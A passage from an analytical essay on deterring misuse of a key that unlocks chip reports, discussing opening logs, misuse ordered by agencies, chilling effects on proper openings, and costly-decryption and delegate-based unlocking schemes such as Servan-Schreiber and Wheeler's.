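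The result is a reason not to assume that every record changes behaviour, but it probably understates how much a log of openings could deter misuse. An officer may use force within seconds, without weighing the consequences. Opening a chip report takes a request, an order and the cooperation of at least three key holders, which leaves time to think about who will read the log entry.

### Misuse that comes from above

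Norway's searchers were private individuals, and the hospital's employees were breaking their employer's rules, so neither result is strong evidence about an agency that orders its staff to misuse the key. The people who would normally punish misuse have then asked for it, so the last of the four chances, the chance of punishment, falls to nearly zero. An employee may instead be punished for refusing. If the chance of punishment is 1 per cent, the product of the four chances drops from 0.09 to 0.0018, and the penalty would have to be more than 550 times the gain to deter misuse.

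According to EFF, agencies logged hundreds of licence-plate searches connected with protests in 2025, including the No Kings demonstrations. The officers apparently didn't fear the log, perhaps because they believed that the searches were proper or that their superiors thought so. Fradella (2026), in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System’s Architecture*, argues that the problem lies in how the system is built and not just in some of its users. Disciplining individuals would not address uses that an institution accepts as normal.

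Publication can lead to penalties from outside the agency. In a review of its work in 2025, EFF credits its research with prompting state and federal investigations and important lawsuits. Those consequences fall on agencies and companies, as they must when the misuse is policy. They also depended on searchable text, including the words officers had typed. If the orders in an opening log are sealed, critics have little to quote until the seals end, and an agency's leaders might expect to have left office by then. A time limit on secrecy is therefore also part of the deterrent, because the prospect of a penalty in ten years deters less than the prospect of one next spring.

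### Discouraging proper openings

If openings fall after a log begins, some of those lost may have been legitimate. Perez-Truglia warns that ending anonymous searches can also discourage legitimate uses of data. In Norway, private citizens supply most of the 3,000 to 4,000 tips that the tax agency receives each year, The Local reports, and some of them may hesitate to search if the subject will see their name. Some opposition politicians there have called for a return to anonymous searches, according to News in English.

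Harsh penalties can deter officials from making even proper requests. Suppose an export officer would lose a job worth $500,000 if reviewers condemned an opening, and that reviewers wrongly condemn one proper opening in 100. Each proper request then costs the officer $5,000 on average. If the request leads to a smuggler, the public benefits, but the officer gets at most a little praise. A cautious officer will therefore leave doubtful reports unopened. Milder penalties and more careful review would reduce this problem, as would a rule protecting officials who told the judge the truth and stayed within the order.

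Auditors could measure both effects by examining a sample of old and new cases. Say that openings fall from 60 to 40 a year when the log begins, and careful audits give these invented results:

| | Before the log | After the log |
|---|---|---|
| Proper openings | 45 | 37 |
| Improper openings | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The log would have prevented twelve improper openings, but also eight proper ones. Whether that is a good result depends on what the eight investigations would have found. Nobody could learn any of this from the total alone, and the FBI's searches of Section 702 data show how hard it is to interpret a falling count when several rules change together. An authority that wants to learn from its log should keep comparable records for a year or two before publishing anything.

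### Making every opening costly

Another approach is to make the key expensive to use, which reduces the gain from misuse whether or not anyone is caught. In 2018, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed requiring an enormous calculation to decrypt each message. Designers could set its cost between $1,000 and $1 million. At $1,000 per report, the 40 openings in the ordinary year would cost $40,000, and opening one report from each of the 200,000 chips would cost $200 million.

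Money is a weak barrier for a rich state, and computation gets cheaper while stored reports wait. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, therefore add what they call a social cost. Their system is for unlocking phones that the police have seized:

1. Each phone secretly picks a set of other phones at random, called its delegates. It encrypts the list so that only a group of custodians, such as courts, universities and civil rights organisations, can read it together.
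2. To unlock the phone, the police ask the custodians to reveal the delegates. The custodians check that the request is lawful, but can't unlock anything themselves.
3. The police find enough of the delegates in person. Each one signs a random number from the locked phone, without its owner having to unlock it.
4. The locked phone checks the signatures and opens.

If the police need 12 of a phone's 18 delegates to unlock it, somebody who secretly controls 15 per cent of all phones has less than a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a given phone without help from honest delegates. At 35 per cent, the chance is still below 1 per cent. The delegates' owners don't learn whose phone it is, only that the police are unlocking one. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler want citizens to notice and be uncomfortable if this happens often, and they compare the inconvenience to jury duty.

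A version for chips would make bulk opening nearly impossible. At 12 visits per report, the 40 openings in an ordinary year would take 480 visits to data centres, while an order to open 5,000 reports would take 60,000. The visits would be required whether or not a reader recognised misuse or a superior punished it, so they would also restrain an agency whose leaders ordered the misuse. No agency could keep the visits quiet, because each report would involve several companies. If 20 companies owned 10,000 chips each, 12 randomly chosen chips would belong to about nine of them on average.

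The method would also damage the anonymity it was supposed to protect. A phone network already has records of who owns each phone, but an inspector who visits 12 chips that nobody suspects learns their locations and owners. Opening 40 reports would identify up to 480 bystanders' chips. Many of these chips would be abroad, where the inspector may have no right to enter. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler suggest drawing delegates from the same region, which would help with access but make a small country's chip owners easier to identify.

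Unmasking a chip would also get harder as its stored report aged, because the report would keep its original list of delegates. In the phone scheme, phones choose new delegates every week or month, so most delegates still work when the police need them. If owners scrap a tenth of their chips every year, fewer than 11 of the 18 delegates would remain after five years on average, and the inspector would usually be unable to find the required 12. Some owners might welcome this as an automatic expiry date, but reports needed for a smuggling case that took six years to surface would expire too.

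The scheme needs secure processors in every device and institutions that can resist government pressure. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler acknowledge that it wouldn't suit a country whose police can silence the delegates. They also foresee that if citizens objected to taking part, officials might remove the delegates instead of unlocking fewer phones.

A small opening authority could impose a milder burden without involving other people's chips. Each opening could require every key holder to send a senior official to the same room, with the judge's order on paper. That would take a day or two per opening, which would be a nuisance at 40 openings a year and impossible at 5,000. The burden would fall equally on good and bad requests, so the authority would have to keep it light enough that an inspector with a real smuggling case would still make the request.
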